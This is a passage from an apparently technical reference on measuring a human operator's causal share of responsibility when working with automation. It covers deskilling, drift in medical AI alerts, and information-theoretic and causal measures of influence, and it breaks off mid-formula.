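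Heydari simulated people, but experiments with medical students suggest that AI can shape which errors people make later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss one in which 86 students made diagnostic decisions, and some of the students had advice from a simulated AI. The AI was usually right but consistently wrong in one difficult class of cases. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI made errors in 26 percent of the cases in that class, compared with 1 percent for the others. In the remaining cases they made almost no errors, compared with 2 percent for the others. They also carried the AI's bias over to ambiguous cases new to both groups, choosing the answer it favoured 76 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent.

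These students had become worse at catching the AI's errors because they now made the same ones. If they worked with the AI again, they would agree with it more often, and the formula would give them a lower share of responsibility even if they never looked at its advice. The theoretical calculation also requires their errors to be independent of the AI's, and they no longer would be.

In a further experiment, 221 students received one of three kinds of AI support and later worked alone. Their overall accuracy was then 65 to 66 percent in all three groups. On cases that depended on a diagnostic criterion nobody had told them about, the students who had received feedback after every decision scored 56 percent, compared with 48 and 46 percent in the other groups. They did worse than the other groups on cases with known criteria. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the correct answer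 to every hidden-criterion case was "positive". The feedback may therefore have taught students to recognise the criterion, or only to say "positive" more readily, but in either case the groups decided differently despite their similar overall accuracy.

A factory that wants to know whether its inspectors can still catch the device's mistakes therefore has to test them on those mistakes. One method Heydari describes is to insert known errors into the work and see who finds them. Inspectors can fail this test through lack of effort as well as skill, so Heydari recommends also testing their ability when they are motivated to do well.

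### Is low involvement the operator's doing?

Suppose two inspectors follow every light, so each has a share of 0 and their logs look the same when a defect gets past them. The factory runs one inspector's line too fast to leave time to look at the items, and after a year this inspector can no longer tell good items from bad. The other has plenty of time but has turned down offers of practice without the device because following the light is easier.

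The ResQu model treats them alike because its calculation leaves out the choices that led to their present habits, whoever made them. One could argue that low involvement is still the operator's doing, since it resulted from many decisions to rely on the automation. This is plausible for the inspector who refused to practise. It is also plausible for Claude Code users who switch on automatic approval, since under the default settings they would have had to approve each action.

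The argument is weaker where someone else decided how people would work. The Polish doctors did not choose which days the AI was active. If its introduction did reduce their unaided detection, the centres' decision to introduce it was a cause of that decline, even if the doctors could have prevented it. Heydari recalls a classic concern about automation, that people remain responsible for handling exceptional cases while losing the practice they need to do so.

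In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who begins with a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 0.3 keeps their skill with the weaker AI but loses it with the stronger one. In both cases they follow the same rule, delegating more when the AI does better, and at each step this improves their immediate results. Whoever supplied the stronger AI affected the outcome, but so did the person's initial habits, because they would have kept their skill with the same AI if they had delegated little enough at the start.

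It also matters whether the operator could still have acted differently when the harm occurred. An inspector who has stopped checking but can still recognise a defect could have prevented the failure by looking, whereas one who has lost the skill could not, although they might have been able to preserve that skill earlier. Heydari suggests that stronger incentives or clearer responsibility may restore effort, while lost ability may require practice or retraining.

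To find out how much past automation contributed to an operator's low involvement, we would have to know how the operator would have developed without it. The factory would need to compare the inspector with similar inspectors who had worked without the device over the same period, or who had regularly inspected some items unaided. Testing the inspector today would show only their present ability. Comparing that with their record from before the device arrived wouldn't be enough, because they might have improved, grown tired of the job or forgotten things anyway.

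## What happens when only the conditions of use change?

As we saw, an inspector who agrees with the device nine times in ten, whichever colour the light shows, has a 47 percent share of the causal responsibility when half of the lights are red and 69 percent when a tenth are. The share rises to 95 percent when only one light in a hundred is red. The inspector follows the same rule in all three cases. The device can also stay the same, because its light turns red less often when defects become rare.

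Once we know the colour, the same uncertainty remains in all three cases. The share rises only because rejections become rarer along with red lights, so we divide that uncertainty by a smaller H(X).

### A real change or an effect of the division?

By some measures, the inspector's contribution has not changed. The inspector overrules the light on one item in ten at every alarm rate. Changing the light from green to red always raises the chance of a rejection by 80 percentage points, so the light's influence on a given item is also unchanged.

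The source of the rejections does change, though. When half of the lights are red, nine in ten rejections follow a red light. When a tenth are red, only half do, and the inspector makes the other half against the device's advice. The higher share reflects this change in where the decisions come from, even though the inspector works the same way as before. A designer may care about where the decisions come from, but a manager can't use the share to tell whether the inspector has become more independent.

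Comparing the responses to each colour is better but can still mislead. In the worked case from the 2019 experiment, the inspector rejects 98 percent of the items with a red light. If defects fall from 40 to 5 percent of all items and the inspector keeps the same cutoffs, the rejection rate for red-light items drops to 94 percent. It drops because more of these items are now intact and some look so good that the inspector accepts them, not because the inspector trusts the light less.

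### Three kinds of drift

Drift, a change in the conditions of use, can affect how often signals occur, the data the automation receives about them, or how serious the consequences of errors are. Each of these changes affects the inspector's decisions in a different way.

If defects become rarer, the device stays as sensitive as before, but a larger share of its red lights are false alarms. At a defect rate of 5 percent, most red lights are false alarms. An inspector who knows this will need stronger evidence before rejecting an item.

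If defects change in a way that makes them harder for the device to detect, its d′ falls. For example, a new supplier's parts might crack in a way that the sensor hardly registers. Both colours of the light then become less reliable, so the inspector should give it less weight.

The lights remain as reliable as before if errors become more or less serious. If the factory starts supplying parts for brakes, for example, missing a defect becomes much worse. The inspector should then reject items on weaker evidence, even though the items and the lights have not changed.

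*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* uses two common terms for changes in the data. Dataset drift is a change in the inputs, such as different laboratory values from a new instrument. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for example after new treatment guidelines. Neither term covers a change in costs, which need not affect the data.

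The table below applies each kind of drift to the worked case, in which the device has a d′ of 2.3 and the inspector a d′ of 1. In the last row, the difference in value between catching and missing a defect rises from 3 points to 30. The device's threshold stays fixed, and the inspector either keeps the old cutoffs or adapts them perfectly.

| Change | Share, old habits | Defects missed / intact items rejected | Share, adapted | Defects missed / intact items rejected |
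|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% / 12% | 12% | 12% / 12% |
| Defects fall from 40% to 5% of items | 17% | 12% / 12% | 55% | 60% / 2% |
| Device's d′ falls from 2.3 to 1 | 18% | 29% / 29% | 69% | 26% / 26% |
| A defect matters ten times as much | 12% | 12% / 12% | 65% | 2% / 51% |

### Rarer defects, step by step

When defects fall to 5 percent of items, the odds that an item is intact rise from 1.5 to 19. The best threshold for an inspector without a device therefore rises from a likelihood ratio of 1 to 12.7. A red light lowers the threshold to 1.8, and a green light raises it to 89. The cutoff after a red light moves from −1.95 to +0.59 standard deviations from the midpoint between intact and defective items, and the cutoff after a green light moves from +1.95 to +4.48.

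The adapted inspector therefore accepts almost everything after a green light. After a red light, the inspector now rejects only 22 percent of the items, down from almost all of them. The inspector now treats a red light as a reason to look more closely at the item, so the share rises to 55 percent.

Of 10,000 items, 500 are now defective. An inspector who keeps the old habits ships 61 defective items and scraps 1,160 intact ones, while one who adapts ships 298 defective items and scraps 163 intact ones. Under the experiment's scoring, adapting is better, with 0.88 points per item compared with 0.75. Accepting every item would score 0.85, which is also better than keeping the old habits.

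But adapting also lets through almost five times as many defects, and 235 of the 298 defects let through had a red light. An investigator who found that the inspector had overruled a correct warning might take this for carelessness, although the scoring rewards it.

The inspector's share is larger mostly because the inspector makes up for the device's outdated threshold. If the supplier reset that threshold for the new defect rate by the same rule as before, the adapted inspector's share would be only 9 percent. Both kinds of error would also become less common, with 50 percent of defects missed and 0.9 percent of intact items rejected.

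Douer and Meyer describe the same effect when an operator and a designer differ in their estimates of how often signals occur or what errors cost. In their example, the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share of causal responsibility is below 10 percent when the two use similar thresholds, and rises to 40 to 50 percent when one threshold is more than ten times the other. Drift can create such a gap even if the operator and designer agreed when the system was installed.

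### Do operators adapt?

People need more evidence to report a signal when signals are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence participants needed rose by an average of 1.8 on a standardised scale, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average may be inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

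The shift was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps confirming that targets are rare. In some earlier categorisation experiments, people who received no feedback shifted in the opposite direction and began to count more borderline cases as members of the rare category. A factory inspector, who seldom hears about individual errors, may therefore adapt less than most laboratory participants.

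Rarity affects experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in the normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half of the cases had cancer.

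These studies show that people adjust to how often signals occur, but they don't show whether people notice when automation becomes less reliable. Lu and Yin (2021) report in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them when they feel confident. Judging the device this way would help the inspector notice if defects began to look different to it, because its agreement with the inspector's confident, correct judgments would fall from 87 to 69 percent. If defects only became rarer, that agreement would stay at 87 percent, even though most red lights would now be wrong.

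People may also trust automation more in unfamiliar conditions. In *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin found that participants relied more on a model for cases unlike those it had learned from, because they thought they did worse on such cases themselves. But the model may also be unreliable on these cases.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

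Hospitals experienced abrupt drift when COVID-19 arrived. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital system admitted its first COVID-19 patient, using the same alert threshold throughout.

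| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but the number of alerts rose by 43 percent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many.

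All three kinds of drift may have contributed. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may really have been deteriorating. The model was built before COVID-19 existed and may have misclassified it as sepsis. With staff and beds under pressure, each unnecessary response was also a greater burden. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell how many of the extra alerts were false. They add that even correct alerts may have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

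Suppose a nurse had acted after 90 percent of alerts and for 10 percent of patients without one, both before and during the outbreak. The nurse's share of causal responsibility would have fallen from 71 to 56 percent simply because alerts became more common. Nurses were probably less consistent than this. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) notes that staff accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Ignoring alerts at random would have raised the nurse's share.

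The nurses detected this drift by doing their jobs. Anyone who compared the number of alerts with the number of patients could also have seen it early, because the share of patients with an alert had reached 15 percent two weeks after the first case. But they could have learned from this comparison only that something had changed, not whether the alerts were wrong.

### When the number of alerts stays the same

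The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its patients will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one unchanged version to the records of more than 5 million veterans a year. Between the first and last years of the study, the proportion of all patients who were admitted or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, it fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. Most of the change came during the pandemic.

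The fall in the outcome rate explains most of this decline. If the algorithm had caught the same percentage of real cases in the last year as at the start, and wrongly flagged the same percentage of other patients, about 15 percent of its flags that year would have been right.

Neither overall accuracy nor the number of flags would have shown the problem. Accuracy was 89.9 percent in both years because the algorithm caught fewer real cases but correctly left more of the other patients unflagged. The number of flags didn't help because the algorithm always flags a tenth of the patients. For the same reason, a doctor who responded to flagged and unflagged patients as before would have had exactly the same share of causal responsibility, although more of the flags were wrong.

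An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the decline. Of 50 patients flagged at the start, about nine would have been admitted or died within 90 days, compared with about seven of 50 flagged at the end. Someone with access to national records could have linked the flags to later outcomes, but only after waiting 90 days. Kolla and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor their algorithms and warn users in real time when a decline is likely to affect care.

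Technical staff can sometimes see signs of drift sooner. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four medical AI systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, which did not change the models or their thresholds. One system predicted which patients would need intensive care within a day. In its first six months, it still ranked patients by risk almost as well as in testing, but its stated probabilities were already becoming unreliable. Across the four systems, unreliable probabilities were most consistently linked to missing or late inputs. Computer logs record these input problems immediately, while confirmed outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to arrive.

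Two of the systems also recorded whether clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts. Kopanitsa found no clear link between these responses and the decline. Clinicians may have noticed the decline without changing how they responded, but a hospital that relied on a rise in overrides as a warning sign would probably have waited too long.

Only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Where monitoring happens, clinicians often do it by hand and at irregular intervals, using averages that can hide a decline in a tool's performance for particular groups of patients.

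### The last safeguard

The device cannot detect that its threshold or its criteria for a defect are out of date, so only the inspector can stop its new errors. Suppose the device's d′ falls from 2.3 to 1. Of the 4,000 defects in 10,000 items, the number given a green light rises from 500 to 1,234. An inspector with the old habits still catches only 7 percent of these, because overruling a green light used to be a mistake in all but the most glaring cases. An adapted inspector would catch 38 percent. An inspector who had correctly learned to trust a good device is therefore particularly likely to miss defects when it gets worse.

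Adapting well to one set of conditions can be dangerous when conditions change again. Suppose the inspector has fully adjusted to a defect rate of 5 percent, and then a bad delivery raises it back to 40 percent. Until the inspector notices, 2,381 of 4,000 defects get through, compared with 489 for an inspector who never adjusted. The device still flags seven in eight defects, but the inspector has learned that most red lights are false. The inspector's share during this period is 62 percent.

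A better working procedure may offer some protection. In experiments reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants searching mammograms for rare cancers missed fewer of them if they searched each image before seeing the computer's marks, with no increase in false alarms. Looking first gives operators their own judgment to compare with the automation's output, though that judgment may be wrong.

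That comparison is no longer possible if the automation handles some cases alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that hospitals can no longer audit disagreements between radiologists and an AI system once radiologists stop reading the images it classifies as normal. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection of those images. The factory could similarly have someone inspect a random selection of green-light items without seeing the light, which could reveal a rise in the device's misses before customers complain.

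## How can a model follow the operator's share from moment to moment?

So far the inspector has looked at each item once, seen one light and made one decision, but many operators deal with events that develop over time. Someone watching the pressure in a tank may form a view in the first minute, see an alarm in the third and open a valve in the fifth. An average over many such events doesn't show whether or when the automation changed the operator's mind.

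Douer and Meyer planned to add time to the ResQu model by measuring the rate at which information passes between the person and the machine, and by including a limit on how much a person can take in, known as channel capacity. The model could then represent how the time a decision takes affects the tendency to rely on the automation. Saad and Meyer used a different approach in 2023.

### The responsibility cliff

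Saad and Meyer base their model on causation strength instead of entropy. They define the automation's influence as the extent to which it moves operators away from their original position, and derive the operator's causal responsibility from that influence. An alarm that merely confirms what the operator already thought would therefore have little influence. The model covers non-stationary events, and they apply it to a test case in which an operator sorts something into one of two categories while the situation changes.

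In this test case, the automation influences people significantly only if its detection sensitivity is high. Even then, it is unlikely to sway an operator whose own sensitivity is also high. Its influence is therefore major only for certain combinations of the two sensitivities.

Influence and responsibility therefore change sharply when the operator's sensitivity changes, for example through fatigue. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff" and want designers and regulators to account for it. A system with the same operator throughout a shift could meet a requirement for meaningful human involvement at the start and fail it by the end.

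The static ResQu model also has a steep slope of this kind. The following figures come from that model, not from Saad and Meyer's. They describe an inspector who starts with a d′ of 1.5 and makes ideal use of the stronger device (d′ = 2.3), with 40 percent of items defective. As the inspector tires, their impressions of the items become noisier. The inspector either notices this and relies more on the light, or keeps the same cutoffs.

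| Inspector's d′ | Share if the inspector notices | Share if the inspector doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1.25 | 22% | 40% |
| 1 | 12% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 69% |

If an inspector's sensitivity halves and they notice, their share of causal responsibility falls by nine-tenths. If they don't notice, their share more than doubles, and the proportion of correct decisions falls from 89 to 79 percent, well below what the device achieves alone.

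### Measures that include the past

Another way to follow influence through time is to keep information theory but let the calculation use earlier lights and decisions. Schreiber proposed such a measure, transfer entropy, in the paper that criticised mutual information for ignoring time. It compares two predictions of what a person will do next. One uses only the person's own past behaviour, and the other also uses the machine's past output. The transfer entropy from the machine to the person is the amount by which the second prediction reduces the uncertainty:

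T = H(Xₜ | past X) − H(Xₜ | past X, past Y).

The inspector who always repeats the previous colour had a share of 1 under the original formula. If the light is red or green at random, the inspector's past decisions don't help predict the next one, but the previous light predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit per decision, which is all of the uncertainty about that decision.

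Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated transfer entropy ten times a second. Six people chatted with someone who spoke through a wheeled robot and could drive it forwards or backwards or turn it on the spot. A camera on the robot measured the distance to the participant. A small neural network used the previous two seconds of distances and robot movements to predict the next distance and how uncertain that prediction was. The researchers then hid the earliest one and a half seconds of the robot's movements from the network. They counted the hidden movements as influential if hiding them made the prediction less certain.

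The end of the robot's approach and the start of its retreat stood out. Participants tended to step back only once the robot had stopped approaching, but they followed immediately when it retreated. An average over the whole conversation would not have shown this difference in timing. However, the data come from only about 15 minutes of conversation. The method also identifies movements that help to predict the participant's position, but these may not have caused the participant to move. For example, a pause in the conversation could have prompted both the driver and the participant to move. Jiang and colleagues kept to neutral topics to limit the effect of what people said.

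To get a share for a whole log, we need to add up the information over all decisions. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, does this. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it for two sequences that influence each other, such as an agent's observations and its actions. For a log of n items, the directed information from the lights to the decisions is

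I(Yⁿ → Xⁿ) = Σ I(Y₁…Yᵢ ; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the lights for items up to and including i provide about decision i, beyond what the earlier decisions provide. Each term includes the current light because the inspector sees it before deciding.

We can now adapt the operator's share so that it includes the past. This extension is this reference's own:

time-aware share = H(Xⁿ‖Yⁿ) / H(Xⁿ),

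where H(Xⁿ‖Yⁿ) = Σ H(Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁, Y₁…Yᵢ).

The denominator of the time-aware share is H(Xⁿ), the uncertainty about the whole sequence of decisions. The numerator adds up the uncertainty that remains about each decision when we know all earlier decisions and all lights so far. Equivalently, the share is 1 minus the ratio of the directed information to H(Xⁿ). If the items are independent of each other and the inspector's habits never change, the past is irrelevant and the time-aware share equals the original share.

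For the inspector who repeats the previous light's colour, only the first decision is uncertain, because there is no earlier light to repeat. If that decision is a guess, the numerator is 1 bit. With random lights, H(Xⁿ) is n bits, so the share is 1/n, or 0.001 for a log of 1,000 items. If each light has a 90 percent chance of matching the one before it, the original formula gives 0.47 and the time-aware share is 0.002. Both time-aware shares are close to 0, as they should be, because the inspector contributes nothing after the first item.

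The time-aware share also corrects the misleading shares from the three two-month logs, if the analyst knows each month's rule and is unsure only of the date of the change. The inspector who obeyed the light for one month and then did the opposite had a pooled share of 1. Recent decisions soon show which rule the inspector is following, so the only uncertainty left is the date of the switch, which accounts for 11 of the 2,000 bits, and the share is 0.005. The inspector who started flipping a coin gets about 0.5 instead of 0.81, and the one who saw more red lights gets about 0.69 instead of 0.47. These are the shares within the periods, obtained without dividing the log.

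### Influence in both directions

The formula uses only the lights up to the current item because later lights may depend on the inspector. Suppose the inspector decides by flipping a coin, and the supplier retrains the device after every item so badly that it just shows the inspector's previous decision. The complete record of lights would then reveal every decision but the last. If the numerator used that record, the inspector's share would be 1/n, even though the inspector determined the lights. The time-aware share is 1 because the lights up to each item don't help predict the inspector's decision about it.

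Abel and colleagues describe a conservation law in which the mutual information between the complete sequences is the sum of the directed information from the first to the second and from the second to the first. In the coin-flipping example, all n − 1 bits run from the decisions to the lights. Separating the directions is essential for machines that learn from their users, since with ordinary mutual information the operator's influence on the machine would be counted as the machine's influence on the operator.

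Massey's version requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two windows of time, holding everything before those windows fixed. An analyst could therefore measure how much the lights in the first hour after an update influenced decisions in the rest of the shift. The influence of consecutive windows adds up to the total, so a designer can see when most of it occurred.

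Abel and colleagues developed the measure for AI agents. They define an agent's plasticity, its openness to what it observes, as the largest directed information from its observations to its actions across a given set of environments. For an inspector and one device, we need only the directed information for that pair. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), a follow-up, also considers a single agent in a specific environment.

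Engineers can also design systems to raise or lower such a measure. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) proposes raising transfer entropy when influence would help two agents cooperate, and lowering it when one should resist the other. A device that raised its transfer entropy to the inspector would reduce the inspector's time-aware share, unless the inspector's decisions also became less predictable from their own past.

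The shortage of data mentioned earlier is worse for these measures. A history of ten items that includes the decisions as well as the lights has about two million possible combinations. Jiang and colleagues avoid counting by training a network to predict, but their results depend on how well it predicts. Any practical version of the time-aware share would need a similar model.

### When prediction is not influence

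Including the past does not remove the effect of a common cause. If the items are independent, the infallible inspector's time-aware share is still 55 percent, because the log does not record each item's condition.

When we measure influence with transfer entropy, an earlier light can seem to affect a later decision even if the inspector ignores the light. Suppose half of the items are defective and defects come in runs, so that each item has a 90 percent chance of being like the one before it. The device classifies 87.5 percent of the items correctly, and the inspector, who ignores it, classifies 80 percent correctly. Once we know the inspector's previous decision, knowing the previous light still reduces our uncertainty about the next decision by 0.05 bits, because the light is further evidence of whether a run of defects is under way.

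Transfer entropy can also understate a causal influence. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (Shao, Logothetis and Besserve, 2022) shows that it can almost vanish when two signals move closely together, even if one strongly drives the other. This happens because the driven signal's past already predicts its future, so the driving signal adds almost no information.

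In the factory, this could happen if the light kept the same colour for long stretches. For an inspector who agrees with the light nine times in ten, the time-aware share is 0.47 if the colour is random for each item. If the colour changes only once in a hundred items on average, it can already be inferred from the inspector's recent decisions, and the lights contribute at most 0.08 bits per decision. The time-aware share is then at least 0.85, although the inspector responds to each light exactly as before.

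### Setting the light

Both errors come from watching the light instead of controlling it. *What Caused What?* (2019) explains the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operation do(Y = red), which means that someone outside the system sets the light to red regardless of what the device detected. The probability that the inspector rejects an item when the light happens to be red can differ from the probability when someone has set it to red. Only the second probability isolates the inspector's response to the light, because a light that someone sets at random gives no information about the item.

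The table compares the two for inspectors who use the stronger device when 40 percent of the items are defective. The comparison assumes the inspectors do not know that anyone has set the light.

| Inspector | Rejects when the light is red / green | Rejects when someone sets it to red / green | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every light | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% |
| d′ = 1, uses the light ideally | 98% / 1% | 95% / 3% | 12% |
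| d′ = 2.3, uses the light ideally | 87% / 7% | 62% / 26% | 47% |
| d′ = 2.3, ignores the light | 74% / 19% | 43% / 43% | 77% |
| Never makes a mistake, ignores the light | 82% / 9% | 40% / 40% | 55% |

The last two inspectors reject the same percentage of items whichever colour someone sets, so the light has no influence on them. For the skilled inspector who uses the light ideally, the rejection rates in the log differ by 80 percentage points between red and green, but setting the light changes the decision on only 36 percent of the items. On the rest, the inspector's own impression is clear enough to determine the decision. The 36 percent figure measures the light's influence more directly than a share of 47 percent does.

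Shao and colleagues apply the same idea at each moment. Their dynamic causal strength builds on the work of Janzing and colleagues, who measured a source's influence on a target by cutting the link between them in the calculation and feeding the target an independent copy of the source's signal. The copy has the same range of values but is unrelated to anything else that is happening. The strength of the link is the difference between the target's actual behaviour and its behaviour with the copy. For the inspector who agrees with the light nine times in ten, the strength is 0.53 bits per decision if half of the lights are red, whether the colour changes constantly or once in a hundred items.

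The result still depends on how often each colour appears. If only a tenth of the lights are red, the copy is also red a tenth of the time, and the strength falls to 0.21 bits. *What Caused What?* avoids this by giving every possible state equal weight, because it aims to describe how a mechanism works rather than how often its inputs occur. With red and green weighted equally, the light's influence on this inspector is 0.53 bits at every alarm rate. A manager should use equal weights to find out whether the inspector has become more independent, and the actual frequencies to find out how much the light contributed to last month's decisions.

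Transfer entropy and dynamic causal strength both miss the device's influence when its signal never varies. Suppose the device tests itself at nine o'clock every morning and shows red for ten items. The inspector doesn't know about the test and rejects nine-tenths of them. If an analyst compares the nine o'clock items from many mornings, the light is always red, so it cannot reduce uncertainty about the inspector's decisions, and transfer entropy is 0. Causal strength is also 0, because an independent copy of the light would always be red too. The original formula therefore gives the inspector a share of 1 for these decisions, although the device prompted most of the rejections. Abel and colleagues find the same limit for plasticity, which is zero for every agent in a completely predictable environment.

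Shao and colleagues solve this by taking the copy from a quiet period before the event. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the link had been cut and the source had behaved normally. If half of the lights are normally red, the self-test's influence is 0.53 bits per item. Shao and colleagues tried this version, relative dynamic causal strength, on simulations and on recordings of short bursts of brain activity, and report that it matched what neuroscientists know about the circuits involved. It requires many similar events that the analyst can align in time, and they warn that poor alignment can distort the apparent direction of influence.

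Calculations like these can replace a real intervention only if the analyst has the right causal model, which for the factory would have to include the condition of each item. Otherwise someone has to intervene on the actual lights. But *When Causal Dynamics Matter* points out that repeated interventions can change the causal structure they are meant to measure, which makes a single average effect misleading. If the factory set every light at random, the inspector would soon learn to ignore them. Setting only 2 percent at random would lower the device's accuracy from 87.5 to 86.7 percent, which the inspector would hardly notice.

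### States that nobody can see

Analysts use models with hidden states to try to explain why the operator's response to the automation has changed, which neither an intervention nor a time-aware share explains. They assume that each decision depends on something the log doesn't record, such as the operator's trust, skill or fatigue, and that this hidden state changes gradually or in jumps. They specify how the state changes and how it affects decisions, then infer the most likely state at each moment from the decisions.

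The simplest version of the model has two states. Suppose the light is red for half of the items, and the inspector either obeys it or flips a coin, switching between the two once every hundred items on average. If the inspector goes against the light, the analyst knows the inspector flipped a coin for that item. If the next six decisions all agree with the light, the probability that the inspector is still flipping a coin falls to 44 percent, and after ten it is 6 percent. Since the operator's share is 0 when obeying the light and 1 when flipping a coin, this probability is also the analyst's estimate of the current share. The estimate changes within about ten items, whereas monthly calculations would take weeks to show the change.

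This speed depends partly on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that the inspector changes state only once in a thousand items, the probability falls below half after nine agreements instead of six. The model also can't detect a state that the analyst has left out, such as an inspector who has started doing the opposite of what the light indicates.

Trust, skill and fatigue affect the inspector's decisions in different ways, so they require different data:

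| Hidden state | What it changes | Data that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the device | The gap between the cutoffs after red and green | Decisions after both colours, and decisions without the light |
| Skill | The inspector's d′ over weeks or months | The true condition of enough items |
| Fatigue | The inspector's d′ or caution within a shift | The time of each decision, how long it took, and breaks |

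A log of lights and decisions is not enough to tell an inspector who distrusts the device from one whose skill has dropped. Suppose two inspectors both start with a d′ of 2.3 and use the stronger device ideally. The first then stops trusting the device and ignores its light, but stays just as skilled. The second's d′ falls to 1.1 without the inspector noticing. Both now overrule 22 percent of the lights, and their shares of causal responsibility are 77 and 76 percent. The split by colour is also similar: the first overrules 26 percent of red lights and 19 percent of green ones, and the second 24 and 20 percent. Their accuracy differs more, as the first judges 87 percent of the items correctly and the second only 80 percent, but the factory has to find out the true condition of the items to measure this. It needs to know which inspector is which because explaining how good the device is could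 help the first, while the second needs rest or training.

Psychologists have long used models that link hidden processes to visible behaviour. Schumacher explains in a dissertation on such models that they are typically fitted to whether a decision was correct and how long it took. They are used to estimate quantities such as how fast a person processes information, how cautious they are and whether they are biased towards one answer. Most of these models leave out change over time. A version for operators would let each quantity vary from one decision to the next and include the automation's output as an influence. A factory can easily record response times but seldom learns which decisions were correct.

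A model's hidden state can also change because of something outside the operator. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes with and without automated help. They sought more help on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. If a new batch of parts is harder to judge, a model that includes trust but not difficulty will show an increase in the inspector's trust in the device. The experiments compared participants' aided performance with a baseline from the same task without automation, which makes this mistake less likely. Valid automation made people more efficient, and in the first experiment it helped more on difficult tasks. That extra benefit was less apparent in the second experiment, where the type of automation varied randomly from trial to trial. An estimate of trust from a period with one steady device may therefore not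 apply when the device keeps changing.

Trust can also change before any decision does. Abel and colleagues note that directed information can measure the influence of observations on an agent's internal state as well as on its actions. After a series of false alarms, the inspector may have stopped trusting the red light but still reject the next few items because they look bad. The log shows no change until a defective item that looks normal gets a red light and the inspector lets it through.

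## After a single harm, how can earlier and later decisions each be given a share?

Suppose the light is green for a cracked glossy item, the inspector accepts it, and it later injures a customer. This happens soon after the update that fixed the device's errors on dark plastic but made it wrong about half of the glossy items. The developer had shipped the update, and the manager had decided not to retrain anyone. We calculated earlier that the inspector's average share just after this update is 14 percent. That figure is an average over many decisions, most of them about other kinds of item, so it does not measure how much the inspector contributed to this injury. The calculation also leaves out the developer and the manager.

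The average over past records that Douer and Meyer proposed in 2023 has the same limits. They also have two measures for a single event. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator, and the other estimates how reasonable the operator's action was.

### What the operator knew and did

The information measure compares three estimates of the probability that the item is defective. One uses only the automation's output, one uses only the operator's own observation, and one combines the two correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the automation's, the less the operator added:

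information share = D(combined, automation) / [D(combined, automation) + D(combined, own)].

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is the square root of H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)].

We can apply this to the less skilled inspector from the 2019 experiment (d′ = 1) with the stronger device (d′ = 2.3). A defective item gets a green light and is as long as the average intact item. The chance that the item is defective is 9 percent judging by the light alone, 29 percent judging by length alone, and 5 percent judging by both. The distances are 0.05 and 0.27, so the inspector's information share is 16 percent. In Douer and Meyer's example, where the operator overruled an alarm, the share was 79 percent.

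The result depends on how well the inspector's device was working that day. If its d′ had dropped to 1, the same light, item and decision would give an information share of 37 percent. An investigator who used the supplier's original test results would then calculate the wrong share.

To rate the action, Douer and Meyer compare its expected value U with that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

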